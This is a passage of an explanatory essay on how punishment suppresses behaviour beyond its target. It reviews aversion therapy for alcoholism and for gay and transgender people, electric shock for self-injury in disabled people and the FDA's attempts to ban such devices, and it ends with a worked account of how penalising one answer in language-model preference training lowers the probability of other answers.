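Beer and wine taste quite different, so the aversion seems to have spread to wine through an idea rather than a taste. The Belfast patients did not show this kind of spread. The evidence for it is limited, though, because Das and colleagues found no clear differences when they compared the groups' ratings of each type of picture directly. A person can also like a picture of wine a little less and still accept a glass of it.

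Every group saw the soft-drink pictures as a contrast, so the experiment doesn't show that the contrast kept the aversion from spreading to cola and coffee or helped it spread to wine. The test also reused the cola and coffee pictures from training. A new picture of lemonade would have shown whether participants had learned that soft drinks in general were harmless, or only that those two pictures were.

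### When the unpleasant event was terror

An even harsher treatment produced a different kind of spread. In the 1960s Sanderson, Campbell and Laverty injected alcoholic patients with succinylcholine, a drug that paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. As the paralysis began, a therapist put a few drops of the patient's favourite drink into his mouth. The first 15 patients stopped breathing for an average of 90 seconds.

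Costello reports a later comparison by the same research group. Twelve patients received the drink while paralysed, 15 were paralysed without it, and 15 held a bottle to their lips without being paralysed. Patients in both paralysed groups were more likely than the others to develop a general aversion, such as becoming upset at pictures or television commercials of alcoholic drinks. So this reaction did not depend on tasting alcohol during the paralysis. Patients given the paralysing drug were also more likely to avoid the particular drink used in the treatment than those not given it.

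This fits the view that frightening events suppress behaviour broadly, at least more closely than the records of emetic treatment do. But the patients knew they were in hospital because of their drinking, and what upset them afterwards was still related to alcohol, so they may have connected the terror with the idea of alcohol. Nobody seems to have checked whether they also became afraid of non-alcoholic drinks such as milk.

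The broader aversion did not help the patients much. Three months later, 3 of the 12 patients who had tasted the drink while paralysed had abstained completely, compared with 6 of the 15 who were paralysed without tasting it and 3 of the 15 who were never paralysed. These differences were not statistically significant. The researchers thought that some patients may have drunk to relieve tension caused by the treatment.

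### Which view fits the drinks

The evidence on drinks best fits the third view, that suppression spreads until the learner finds and uses a difference. The Belfast patients distinguished whisky from other alcohol, although their doctors would have preferred the aversion to extend to other alcohol too. The 82 hospital patients distinguished alcoholic from non-alcoholic drinks. A general loss of activity explains neither result, though it may explain part of the reaction to paralysis.

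These results give little support to the view that punishment suppresses only the punished response, but they don't count much against it either, because emetic treatment was not purely punishment. Still, if lifting a glass and swallowing had themselves become aversive, the Belfast patients would have had trouble with beer too.

To predict which drinks a patient will come to dislike, the third view must also specify which differences between drinks matter for a given unpleasant event. For nausea, these are mostly differences in flavour, especially strong and unfamiliar flavours. People can tell a glass from a mug as easily as whisky from beer, yet nausea attaches far more readily to the whisky than to the glass. Someone who falls ill after eating a familiar dinner with an exotic chutney is therefore more likely to go off the chutney. Similarly, a hospital has less reason to worry about the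 patient's usual lemonade than about a new herbal tea served shortly before the session.

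## What was lost besides the target in aversion therapy for sexual behaviour

Homosexuality is not an illness, and the clinicians who treated it with shock and nausea did not reliably change anyone's orientation. The American Psychological Association's *Appropriate Therapeutic Responses to Sexual Orientation* (2009) covers 55 studies published between 1960 and 2007 and concludes that lasting change was uncommon. Developing an aversion to whisky usually benefited a drinker, but a gay man who developed an aversion to men lost something even if the treatment did exactly what the clinician intended.

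After aversion therapy, a man might feel nothing for men and still feel whatever he had felt for women before. Or he might lose sexual feeling altogether, avoid being close to anyone, or become depressed. Clinicians often measured responses to women because they hoped to make their patients heterosexual. They seldom measured mental health, and when they did, they rarely measured it well.

### The two main procedures

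By the early 1960s, clinicians were treating sexual behaviour with the nausea drugs used for alcoholism. In a 1964 article reproduced by Box Turtle Bulletin (2008), McGuire and Vallance objected that nobody could be sure when or whether the nausea would start; a therapist can time a shock exactly. According to Davison and colleagues, researchers at the Maudsley Hospital also thought that apomorphine, one of these drugs, caused too much discomfort. Garcia and Koelling found that rats connected sickness with tastes but shock with lights and clicks. Since pictures have no taste, this suggests another reason to expect shock to work better.

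One common procedure was to give a shock when the patient became aroused by a picture or a fantasy. In 1968 the psychiatrists John Bancroft and Isaac Marks described a version used at the Maudsley on 40 men, 14 of whom they called transvestites or transsexuals. Transgender Map's *John Bancroft* says that these 14 got shocks twice a day for about two weeks. They came while the patient was cross-dressing or imagining it, or when a gauge on his penis detected an erection.

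These versions punish different things. A shock for an erection punishes arousal itself, whatever caused it. If a man has erections in the clinic only when he looks at pictures of men, he gets no evidence that an erection with a woman would be safe. His arousal then has the same role as Roberts's tumbler, because it is harmless, accompanies the target, and never occurs in the clinic without the unpleasant event. If suppression depends on what the learner can tell apart, this procedure could reduce sexual response in general. A man who was also aroused by pictures of women, and got no shocks for it, could learn the difference.

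Feldman and MacCulloch developed the other main procedure, anticipatory avoidance, at Crumpsall Hospital in Manchester. The patient saw a picture of someone of the same sex. Pressing a button in time removed the picture, prevented the shock and brought up a picture of someone of the other sex. In an essay quoted by Spandler and Carr, a woman treated there in 1965 recalled that the shock sometimes came as soon as the picture appeared, sometimes after 30 seconds and sometimes not at all. She found the waiting perhaps more unpleasant than the shock.

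In *Treatments of homosexuality in Britain since the 1950s*, a set of interviews published by King, Smith and Bartlett in 2004, a mental health nurse recalled a similar arrangement with a lever. The pictures went from attractive men to unattractive men, then to unattractive women, and finally to attractive women. Therapists often gave shocks irregularly because they believed this would make the learning last longer.

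Therapists paired pictures of women with relief from shock to make the pictures attractive. But repeatedly feeling relieved at the sight of something does not make a person desire it. The American Psychological Association calls the effect of aversive treatments on arousal to the other sex negligible.

### One symptom at a time

In *Transvestism and Fetishism* (1967), Marks and Gelder used shock as a research tool as well as a treatment. They treated five men, taking each man's symptoms one by one and measuring erections and attitudes after each stage, to see how the symptoms were related. A reader of the British Journal of Psychiatry asked in a letter headed *Aversion Therapy* why they had treated the men at all.

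The design could distinguish the three views of punishment. Suppose stockings, slips and women all arouse a man, and the therapist gives shocks only for stockings. If punishment suppresses behaviour in general, he should respond less to all three. If it suppresses only what is punished, he should respond less to stockings alone. On the third view, he should at first respond less to slips as well, because they resemble stockings, but his response to slips should return as he handles them without being shocked.

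Psychologists usually cite the study for its selective effect. Patients stopped responding to each garment once the therapist had paired it with shock, but they still responded to women and to the garments not yet treated. This is strong evidence against a general loss of sexual response in these patients. But the measurements may have helped keep the effect narrow. Each test of an untreated garment gave the patient a safe trial with it, without shock, much like the soft drinks at the Shadel hospital. Patients in ordinary clinics, which did not run such tests, may have lost more of their sexual response.

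Marks, Gelder and Bancroft (1970), in *Sexual Deviants Two Years after Electric Aversion*, followed up 24 patients treated for transvestism, fetishism or sadomasochism. They judged from their earlier studies that the shocks themselves, rather than the attention and encouragement that came with them, had reduced the symptoms. This supports an effect on the target behaviour, but it doesn't show whether a man who had stopped cross-dressing enjoyed sex with his wife as much as before.

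Mormonr's *University of Pittsburgh study utilizing shocks for aversion therapy* excerpts a report of a single case from 1974, in which Lynn Rehm and Ronald Rozensky treated a gay man by pairing slides of men with shocks. Over three sessions he saw slides 140 times and got 52 shocks. He then said that the slides no longer attracted him and that he had stopped noticing attractive men in the street. The effect had apparently spread from photographs to real men, whom the therapists had never paired with shock.

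But the patient still had frequent unprompted sexual fantasies about men. If the shocks had dulled his sexual feelings in general, the fantasies should have faded too. The therapists then had him signal when he had a fantasy clearly in mind, and shocked him at the signal. After two sessions he said the fantasies had essentially disappeared.

All of this comes from what one man told his therapists, and he could have ended the shocks by saying the fantasies had gone. The American Psychological Association cites the case as one in which the patient did not always abstain from sex with men when he had the opportunity.

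### Bancroft's ten patients

In *Aversion Therapy of Homosexuality*, Bancroft (1969) reported a pilot study of ten men, each of whom had at least 30 sessions. The men looked at photographs of nude men while imagining sex with men, and received shocks according to how their penis responded.

According to the American Psychological Association, three of the men had a lasting drop in interest in men, and all three had been attracted to both sexes beforehand. The men who had felt no attraction to women showed no lasting change in arousal or attraction. Four of the ten were having less sex with men at follow-up.

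The treatment harmed more patients than that. Half of them had ill effects, including four with depression, two with anxiety related to the treatment, one with suicidal thoughts, one with impotence and one with relationship problems. (The review gives these as percentages of 16 men, but 10% of 16 is not a whole person. The numbers here assume ten men, as in the subtitle of Bancroft's paper.)

The impotence is the clearest candidate for collateral suppression, since shocks for erections might have taught the man that erections were dangerous. One case is weak evidence, though, because impotence has many causes and there was no untreated group. Depression is harder to classify. A man who went through 30 sessions of shock hoping to become heterosexual, and did not, may have been depressed by the failure rather than by the shocks. He would probably not have had that disappointment without the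 offer of treatment.

### What happened to arousal by women

Larger trials give a better idea of how often the effect spread. The Australian psychiatrist Neil McConaghy ran several in Sydney. Davison (2020), in *Sex, Psychiatry and the Cold War*, writes that McConaghy was bisexual and rejected the idea that sexual orientation could be changed. He therefore had less reason than some of his colleagues to look for evidence that patients had become heterosexual.

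The American Psychological Association reports that in a 1969 trial of aversion therapy with 40 men, some became less aroused by sexual pictures of every kind. About 16% became more aroused by women, and two men (5%) became more aroused by men. Half of the 40 had responded to women before treatment, and the results don't show how many of them were in the group that became more aroused by women. A therapist might have counted such a man as newly heterosexual when he had been attracted to women all along.

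The review gives two accounts of McConaghy's 1972 trial. In one, men who had responded to female nudes before treatment responded less afterwards, while in the other, responses to women did not change. Both could be true, because men who did not respond to women beforehand could not respond less afterwards. Suppose 20 men score 10 on a measure of arousal by women and another 20 score 0. If treatment lowers each score in the first group by two points, the average for all 40 falls only from 5 to 4, which a small trial could easily miss. To find out whether the effect spread, researchers have to look separately at the men who responded to women at the start.

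The review concludes that some treatments lowered arousal by the other sex, at least in the short term, and that aversive treatment may affect sexual arousal indiscriminately. This is the best evidence for a general loss, but most of it comes from trials that compared one treatment with another. The men's responses to women would also have fallen if they had all grown bored with the pictures or were nervous in a room where they had received shocks, and in that case their responses might have recovered at home.

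In the only trial that compared treated men with untreated ones, Tanner gave shocks to eight men and none to another eight in 1974. Eight weeks later, the treated men had smaller erections than the untreated men in response to pictures of men, so boredom was not the whole explanation. But the treated men had sex with men just as often. They also reported more fantasies about women, although pictures of women did not give them larger erections than before.

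Other trials suggest the same gap between the laboratory and daily life. In a 1977 review, Adams and Sturgis combined seven controlled studies with 179 participants:

| Outcome after treatment | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Less arousal by the same sex | 34% |
| Less sex with the same sex | 18% |
| More arousal by the other sex | 26% |
| Sex with the other sex | 8% |

None of these four outcomes would identify a patient who had lost sexual interest in both sexes. He would count as improved in the first two rows and as not improved in the last two. A count of patients who responded less to both sexes would have been more useful.

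Clinicians did record a few complete losses. In a 1973 experiment by McConaghy and Barr, one of 46 men (about 2%) lost all sexual feeling and dropped out for that reason. Two others became severely depressed during treatment and four mildly depressed. The true risk of complete loss may be higher than 2%, because many patients dropped out of the early studies and researchers could not ask them what happened later. No other experiment in the review reported any side effects, probably because most researchers didn't look for them.

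Case reports record other harms. Two groups of clinicians described debilitating depression, stomach trouble, nightmares and anxiety. Another patient began to abuse alcohol after treatment and was readmitted to hospital, though it is unclear how much the treatment contributed. We can't estimate from these cases how often such harms occurred.

### What patients and staff remembered

Decades later, Smith, Bartlett and King (2004) interviewed 29 former patients and two patients' relatives for a British oral history, a companion to the interviews with staff. Spandler and Carr report that only one of the 29 was a woman. Most of the patients had been distressed by their attraction to their own sex, and the people they confided in had thought they needed treatment. The American Psychological Association lists these interviews among the studies in which people reported harm from attempts to change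 their orientation.

Across those studies, people reported difficulty with intimacy, sexual problems, isolation, worse relationships with their families, self-hatred and thoughts of suicide. This is a much wider range of losses than any laboratory recorded. But many participants had been through religious programmes or talking therapy without shocks, so their experiences are poor evidence of what shock itself suppresses. Shame may explain them better. Someone whose therapist taught them to see their desires as a disorder might avoid intimacy even if the therapist never used anything painful.

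The staff interviews are more specific about sexual feeling. King and colleagues identified 44 professionals who had given or knew about these treatments, and interviewed 30 of them. One clinical psychologist said the data he had looked at contained plenty of evidence that the treatment inhibited patients' sexual behaviour, and that nobody had put anything in its place. "They were psychologically castrated if you like", he said. This is one person's summary of unpublished impressions many years later, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage done by his own profession.

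Women are almost absent from the trials. Spandler and Carr searched archives, anthologies and the medical literature and found about ten who had received aversion therapy in England, some of whom might be the same person under different names. Two of them, Maureen and Janice, couldn't bear to be near women for about three months. This aversion extended beyond sexual behaviour. For a teenager in the 1960s, being near women would have been part of going to school, shopping, using changing rooms and seeing most of her friends, so the loss was large even though it was temporary.

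A 1974 letter to a gay newspaper implied that another woman had killed herself after treatment in north-east England the year before. Spandler and Carr could not verify this claim and think the letter might have referred to a suicide attempt.

Davison's history draws on McConaghy's private papers, the medical literature, the gay press and interviews, not on a countable sample. It is mainly useful for showing how practitioners' understanding of the treatment differed from patients' experience of it. Some practitioners took up shock because it seemed more scientific than psychoanalysis and therefore more humane, but according to Davison, their patients did not find it humane.

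### One patient, two records

The woman who described the waiting in her essay appears in MacCulloch and Feldman's 1967 report on 43 patients at Crumpsall. She was one of two 18-year-old women in the report who had been in a relationship with each other. MacCulloch and Feldman wrote that both had improved greatly and showed no homosexual fantasy, interest or practice. She wrote her essay about 20 years later, sent it to Spandler and Carr after finding out about their research, and recognised herself in the published description.

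One woman was isolated and unhappy in 1965 and could see no future as a lesbian. The psychologists gave her a temporary job as a receptionist at the hospital so that they could treat her in her lunch breaks, and she had about 20 sessions. Afterwards she took their advice and went out with men, with little success. She eventually discovered feminism, came out as a lesbian and stopped forcing herself to be heterosexual. By then she regarded the treatment as violence.

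Both records could be accurate. She may well have told the psychologists, when they asked, that she had no interest in women. But they recorded her relationships with men as progress, and she came to see those relationships as part of the harm the treatment had done. A follow-up of a year or two would probably have missed this, because she took much longer to decide that the relationships were a mistake.

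Laboratory studies and later accounts disagree in large part because researchers measured responses to chosen pictures over weeks or months, while interviewers asked people about their whole lives. A man might respond normally to a picture of a woman two months after treatment and still be unable to relax in bed with anyone ten years later.

The two kinds of evidence also come from different people. Box Turtle Bulletin's *Today In History, 1967* (2016) reports that other researchers suspected Feldman and MacCulloch's patients had been selected before they reached the clinic, which would have raised the success rate. *'Queer' treatments*, an oral history of British patients, relied partly on participants to put researchers in touch with others. This would have made it hard to find someone who had married, told nobody about the treatment and felt content. It would also have made it hard to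 find someone who had given up on sex and relationships and did not want to talk about it, so it isn't obvious that the interviews exaggerate the harm.

Patients also had strong reasons to tell their therapists that the treatment had worked. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967, and some courts offered treatment as an alternative to prison. A psychiatrist told King and colleagues that such patients were "motivated to say things that weren't actually true". Others would have said anything to avoid more shocks. These lies hide collateral losses as well as failure, because a man who has told his doctor that he is now attracted to women can hardly report that he is no longer attracted to anyone.

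Some people who spoke well of the treatment were sincere, not lying to escape it. In a 1967 survey by the psychologist Eva Bene, two women said that shock treatment had failed and that they were still attracted to women, yet one rated it as some help and the other as a great help. They may have valued having someone to talk to, or the relief of having tried. A therapist who asked only whether they felt better would have misjudged what the shocks had done.

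Erection gauges were meant to avoid relying on patients' honesty, but researchers could still choose a score that hid a general loss of response. At a symposium on convicted sex offenders held by the Special Hospitals Research Unit, the British psychologist Mike Cliffe suggested measuring one sexual drive relative to another, partly because patients tended to "fake good". This measure has the same flaw as the preference ratio for rats with two levers, because a man's score stays the same if his responses to men and to women both fall by half.

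## What else changed when self-injury was punished with shock

People who went through aversion therapy could describe what they had lost, though many hid it from their therapists. When clinicians used shock to punish self-injury, their patients were mostly children and adults with autism or intellectual disabilities. Many of them could not speak, so our knowledge of how the rest of their behaviour changed depends on what observers chose to count.

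### Why clinicians chose shock

Severe self-injury can blind a child or break bones, and hospital staff often tied patients down to prevent it. A child in restraints can't play, walk around or eat without help. Clinicians who favoured shock weighed a few seconds of pain against the loss of nearly every other activity.

Behaviour analysts still defend the early work on these grounds. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* points out that the American psychologist Ole Ivar Lovaas used shock for self-injury that threatened children's lives. Shock also fitted Azrin and Holz's advice, because an adult with a hand-held device could deliver it immediately and at full strength.

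Lovaas also used shock to punish harmless behaviour. *Ableism in Applied Behavior Analysis* cites a Life magazine article about his work, "Screams, Slaps, and Love", which described shocks given to an autistic girl named Pamela when her attention drifted during reading lessons and she started grimacing and gesturing. The paper argues that behaviour analysts have unintentionally contributed to prejudice against autistic people, partly by attending to what a behaviour looks like and neglecting why the person does it. Autistic people object in particular to attempts to stop harmless repetitive movements, and one of them, Msumba, has described being shocked for such movements.

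Disabled people's organisations reject the idea that shock is a treatment with regrettable side effects. Disability Rights California and other signatories told the US government in a joint comment, "Contingent electric shock is not 'treatment'". The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, which autistic people run, wrote that people "continued to suffer from painful and dangerous electric shocks" while officials deliberated. Susan Mizner, director of the disability rights programme at the American Civil Liberties Union, called the devices "essentially human cattle prods" and said that using them to make people comply was barbaric.

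These objections would stand even if the shocks suppressed only self-injury. Finding no collateral suppression can address concerns about side effects, but it can't show that hurting someone without their consent is acceptable.

### A climbing girl and her mother

*The effects and side effects of punishing the autistic behaviors of a deviant child* (Risley, 1968) did more than any other study to draw attention to side effects, although it was not about self-injury in the usual sense. It describes the treatment of a six-year-old girl who climbed on everything. She had scars from many falls and had lost her front teeth in a fall from the outside of her house. Ignoring the climbing, isolating her after it and rewarding her for other behaviour had all failed.

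Risley then shocked her on the leg whenever she climbed a bookcase in the laboratory. She soon stopped climbing there but continued at home, so her mother began using the device too. Within a few days, the girl's climbing at home fell from an average of 29 times a day to about two.

Risley looked for the losses that would be expected if punishment suppressed behaviour generally, but found none. The girl made more eye contact with him. When he later stopped her rocking by shouting at her and shaking her, she became easier to teach. He concluded that the side effects were mainly desirable.

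Risley studied only one child, but if the shocks had frightened her in general, she should have become quieter at home as well. She evidently learned that climbing was dangerous in one place and had to learn separately that it was dangerous in another. The increase in eye contact is harder to interpret, because Risley was also teaching her to look at people and rewarding her for it. Without the rewards, the shocks might have reduced eye contact.

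### Three children who hurt themselves

Lovaas and Simmons (1969), in *Manipulation of self-destruction in three retarded children*, reported two ways of stopping self-injury. In the first, they left children alone in a room where they could hurt themselves and nobody came to comfort them. The self-injury faded over successive days, but only after one child had hit himself thousands of times. Self-injury also increased when adults responded to it with sympathetic attention. Both findings suggest that attention helped maintain it.

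An adult gave each child a painful shock as soon as the child hit himself or herself. The self-injury stopped immediately and came back when the shocks ended. It stayed low only in the places and with the people the child associated with shock. One boy at first stopped hitting himself only with the adult who had shocked him. After a second adult also shocked him, he stopped in front of other adults too.

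We would expect that second step if suppression depends on what the learner can tell apart. When only one adult had shocked the boy, he could treat that adult as the danger, but after a second adult had done so, the simplest rule left to him was that any adult might shock him. Das and colleagues used several pictures of beer for the same reason.

The researchers also recorded two unpunished behaviours. As the boy's self-injury fell, he whined less and pulled away from adults less. Lovaas and Simmons said such changes were in a "clinically desirable direction", and most later reviewers counted them as benefits.

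It is debatable whether less whining should count as an improvement. A boy who can't speak may whine because he is tired or in pain, and if he stops, his carers lose one of the few signs they have. He might whine less because he is happier out of restraints, because whining used to bring the same attention as hitting, or because he is afraid to make a noise near someone who has hurt him. If he is afraid, the fall in whining is collateral suppression, even if it makes the staff's work easier.

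He also stayed closer to adults, which counts against fear, though not decisively, since moving away might have seemed risky too. Comparing how much he whined with different adults would have been a better test. If he was afraid, his whining should have fallen mainly with the two adults who had shocked him, whereas if he was happier, it should have fallen with everyone. Recording his whining when he was hungry or unwell would also have helped.

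### A boy who improved only where staff shocked him

Birnbrauer (1968), in *Generalization of punishment effects*, described an institutionalised boy with a severe intellectual disability. Staff used shock to punish his destructive and aggressive acts, but he improved only in the situations where they gave the shocks.

Self-injury can stop in the treatment room while the daily total barely falls, or even rises. Suppose a boy is awake for 14 hours a day and hits himself 50 times an hour wherever he is, for a total of 700 times a day. Staff shock him for an hour a day in one room until he no longer hits himself there. His rate in that room has fallen by 100%, but he still hits himself 650 times a day, a fall of 7%. If punishment contrast then raises his rate elsewhere by a tenth, to 55 an hour, he hits himself 715 times a day, more than before treatment.

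If he has learned only that one room is dangerous, the treatment will fail to stop his self-injury elsewhere, but it will also do little damage to his harmless behaviour there. He may stop singing in that room but will probably go on singing in the garden.

Clinicians who wanted a wider effect had to deliver shocks in more places, as Risley did by giving the girl's mother a device. Residents of the Judge Rotenberg Center in Massachusetts wear a device called the Graduated Electronic Decelerator, which staff can trigger by remote control. Staff can therefore punish self-injury in every room, which should suppress it more effectively than Birnbrauer's procedure did, but it also leaves residents without a safe place. In Estes's account, fear fades when an animal spends time in a box without shock, and a resident who wears the device all day is rarely away from the signal for shock. Behaviour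 that could recover in the garden after treatment in one room might not recover when the device is worn everywhere, unless the resident learns precisely which acts bring shock. The early studies don't show whether this happened, because none of them used a worn device like this one.

### Play, lessons and eye contact

A few researchers planned from the start to measure harmless behaviour, rather than only mentioning it after the treatment had worked. They did not use shock, so their results are better evidence about punishment in general than about shock.

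In *Increasing spontaneous play by suppressing self-stimulation in autistic children*, Koegel and colleagues (1974) observed two autistic children who spent much of their time on repetitive movements and rarely played with toys. The researchers first let the children move as they liked, then suppressed the movements with a sharp "No!" and a slap or a brief hold on the moving body part. They later stopped doing this, then started again. Although nobody rewarded them for playing, both children more often played with toys in the usual way while the adults were suppressing their movements, and this play declined when the adults stopped.

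The return to the first condition makes it unlikely that the children were just getting used to the toys. The increase in play also counts against a general loss of activity, because children who had become afraid of the room should have played less. But the experiment does not show why play increased. Children can't hold a toy train while their hands are flapping, so freeing their hands might have been enough. The experiment had no condition in which something gentler replaced the slap, such as an adult offering a toy whenever the flapping began.

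Koegel and colleagues also measured only what the adults valued. Many autistic people say that repetitive movements help them to cope with stress or noise. For them, losing the movements is a disadvantage, although this loss was the intended effect and therefore not collateral. The study did not test whether the children were calmer or more distressed during the slaps. Their play does not show this, because a child can push a toy train along a track in either state.

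In *Side effects of therapeutic punishment on academic performance and eye contact*, Rolider and colleagues (1991) tested whether people learn less from someone who punishes them. Two therapists taught each of two people with developmental disabilities every day. While one therapist taught, the other stood close behind the learner. Neither therapist punished any behaviour during the baseline. After that, one of them delivered all the punishment for inappropriate behaviour, whether she was teaching or standing behind the learner. Each learner had a different punisher, and for one learner the therapists later exchanged roles.

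Both learners mastered the task only when the therapist who punished them taught it, and they made more eye contact with her. On Sidman's account, they should have looked away from her and learned more from her colleague.

Two women served as punisher, so the result did not depend on one of them being a better teacher. Both women were in the room throughout, and misbehaviour was equally likely to be punished whoever was teaching. A learner who responded only to the actual risk should have behaved the same in both kinds of lesson. Instead, both learners misbehaved less, and needed punishing less often, when the punisher was in front of them, so seeing her seems to have affected them more than the rule she was enforcing.

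So the learners may have learned more simply because fewer interruptions left more time for teaching. The eye contact is also ambiguous, because people look at someone they like but also watch someone who might hurt them. The researchers could have tested which it was by letting the learners choose a therapist to sit with after the lesson. Choosing the therapist who had punished them would have been good evidence that they were not avoiding her, while choosing her colleague would have made their attentiveness in lessons look more like caution.

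### What the reviews counted

By the end of the 1960s, advocates of punishment considered the question of side effects largely settled. Baer (1968) said in *A case for the selective reinforcement of punishment* that the side effects in the work of Risley and Lovaas were "almost entirely desirable ones".

Lichstein and Schreibman (1976) checked this impression in *Employing electric shock with autistic children*, a review of the side effects researchers had reported. Most were favourable: children became more sociable, seemed happier or improved in behaviour that nobody had punished. The unfavourable ones included fear of the shock device, distress, and increases in other problem behaviour. The review is useful evidence that good effects can occur and that several research groups found them. Its count of harms is much less informative, because it could include only harms that researchers had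 looked for and chosen to publish.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 100 studies of shock exist. A child gains some desirable behaviour in 30 of them and loses some harmless behaviour in another 30. In 80 studies the researchers record the sort of behaviour that would reveal a gain, such as eye contact, because they are trying to teach it. In only ten do they record anything that would reveal a loss, such as humming or drawing. If the studies that looked are typical of the rest, a reviewer will find this:

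| Side effect | Studies in which it occurred | Studies that looked for it | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in desirable behaviour | 30 | 80 | 24 |
| Loss of harmless behaviour | 30 | 10 | 3 |

Gains appeared in 24 of the 80 studies that measured them, and losses in three of the 10 that measured them, so both rates are 30%. A reviewer who instead divides both counts by all 100 studies may wrongly conclude that benefits are eight times as common as harms.

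Even that correction is accurate only if observers detect every loss when they look. If they notice only half, the ten careful studies will report one or two losses, and the estimate will be around 15%. Selective publication would distort it further, because a clinician who would write up a patient's success in no longer hitting himself may try another treatment and publish nothing if the patient becomes silent and withdrawn.

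The early literature probably understates the harm from shock more than it overstates it, because most of it came from people who used shock and believed in it. Some reports could still overstate the harm. Researchers who expect harm may describe ordinary crying as trauma, and a patient who deteriorates after years of severe self-injury might have deteriorated without shock.

Van Oorsouw and colleagues (2008), in *Side effects of contingent shock treatment*, looked for both positive and negative side effects in nine people treated with shock for severe self-injury or aggression. They recorded positive and negative utterances, socially appropriate behaviour and time off work. On each measure, the people either improved or did not change from baseline, and the researchers found no negative side effects.

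This is better evidence than an unsystematic remark that a patient seemed happier, but it could still have missed a lot of harm. If a particular loss affected 28% of people treated this way, there would be about a 5% chance that nobody in a sample of nine had it (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). The four categories could also miss someone who gave up a favourite activity but spoke and worked as before. One of the researchers, Matthew Israel, founded the Judge Rotenberg Center, so he had an interest in the result.

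Lerman and Vorndran (2002) were more cautious than the earlier reviewers. In *On the status of knowledge for using punishment*, they compared laboratory findings with what clinicians needed to know and found large gaps. Researchers had done little to find out how long suppression lasts in ordinary life, how to maintain it when staff punish less often, or how to extend it to places where the punisher is absent. They had also studied indirect effects, such as changes in unpunished behaviour, too little. Much of the detailed knowledge came from short experiments on animals, while patients might live with a punishment programme for years.

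Lerman and Vorndran wanted more research on punishment. They did not conclude that it was harmless or that clinicians should never use it. That research has become harder to do because fewer clinicians now use punishment and many would refuse to take part in a trial of shock, so the gaps in the early studies may never be filled.

### The attempt to ban the devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had to decide whether to allow shock even though the trials were missing. In 2016 it proposed banning shock devices for self-injury and aggression, and it finalised the ban in March 2020.

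*Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2020) listed burns, tissue damage and pain among the physical risks. The psychological risks included depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, worsening of the original symptoms, and other problem behaviour in place of the punished behaviour. They also included learned helplessness, the passivity that Seligman and Maier observed in dogs. If a person stopped hitting himself because he had become too passive, a count of blows might make the treatment look successful.

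The list shows which harms the agency considered credible, but not how often each occurs. The problem that made the favourable reviews unreliable also applies here. MDedge, a medical news service, reported the agency's concern that many of the people exposed to the devices might be unable to communicate how much pain they were in. Someone who cannot say that a shock hurts is even less likely to be able to say that he no longer enjoys music. But a regulator weighs this gap in the evidence differently than a reviewer does. The FDA can ban a device that presents an unreasonable and substantial risk, and when other treatments exist, it can judge the risk unreasonable without knowing the exact rate of every harm.

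The Judge Rotenberg Center is the only place in the country known to use the devices. Its officials say they use them with clients for whom other treatments have failed. The center challenged the ban, and a federal appeals court in Washington overturned it in 2021. The FDA had banned the devices for one purpose while leaving similar ones legal for others, such as giving up smoking, and the judges held that the law did not let the agency ban a single use in this way. The court did not object to the agency's evidence on harm.

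Congress then changed the law to give the FDA that power, and in March 2024 the agency proposed the ban again. According to the Administration for Community Living, a federal agency for older and disabled people, the FDA had found that new information supported the earlier conclusions about risk. The new proposal also excludes devices used for purposes such as quitting smoking. An FDA official quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, estimated that about 50 people had a treatment plan that allowed staff to shock them.

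The public comment period closed on 28 May 2024. Disability Scoop reported in *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) that the FDA's agenda listed a final rule for May 2026. That month appears to have passed without one, leaving the ban a proposal and the devices in use.

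## Which other answers a penalty makes less likely in a language model

Researchers have found that penalising one of a language model's answers often makes other answers less likely too, sometimes including the answer they were trying to encourage. They can calculate the probability of any answer before and after the penalty, whereas clinicians who punished self-injury could record only a few of the other behaviours that might have changed.

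### How a penalty reaches other answers

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of token i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the model uses the same weights for every answer.

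A model with only three possible answers is enough to show how penalizing one answer affects the others. Each answer has three features, and its score is the sum of each feature times its weight. Answer A has the features (1, 0, 0). A' is similar, with (0.8, 0.6, 0), and C, with (0, 0, 1), has nothing in common with either. The three weights are the same for every answer and start at zero, so every answer begins with a score of 0 and a probability of 1/3.

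A developer now penalises A. Training then changes the weights in the direction that lowers A's log probability fastest. This direction is the average of all the answers' features, weighted by their probabilities, minus A's features. The average is (0.60, 0.20, 0.33), so one step of size 1 sets the weights to (−0.40, 0.20, 0.33).

| Answer | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
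|---|---|---|---|
| A (penalised) | −0.40 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| A' (similar) | −0.20 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| C (unrelated) | +0.33 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

A' became less likely although nobody penalised it. If its features had been (0, 1, 0), with no overlap with A, the same step would have raised its probability to 0.42.

An answer can also lose probability without resembling the penalised one. Suppose three answers have no features in common and start with probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. One training step that penalises the first changes their scores by −0.90, +0.60 and +0.30, because the step raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability. The probabilities become about 0.03, 0.71 and 0.26. The third answer becomes less likely even though its score rose, because the score of the second, already the most likely, rose by more. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland call this squeezing. As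 *ECHO* (2026) summarises their result, a penalty on rejected tokens shifts probability towards tokens the model already rated as highly likely.

Squeezing can make a model's output less varied. *ECHO* notes that developers have penalised unwanted tokens to reduce repetition, yet penalising rejected answers in preference training can lead to repetition.

Real models are more complicated than the example because a training step also changes how the model computes the features. The model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so penalizing an answer to one question can affect its answers to others.

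### The rejected answer in preference training

Developers often train a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [change in log probability of the preferred answer − change in log probability of the rejected answer])

The changes are measured from a fixed copy of the model, usually the one training started from. σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how much a given gap counts.

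The loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's log probability changes relative to the rejected answer's. If the preferred answer's log probability falls from −10 to −15 while the rejected answer's falls from −12 to −25, the gap between them grows by 8 and the loss decreases, even though the preferred answer is now about 150 times less likely.

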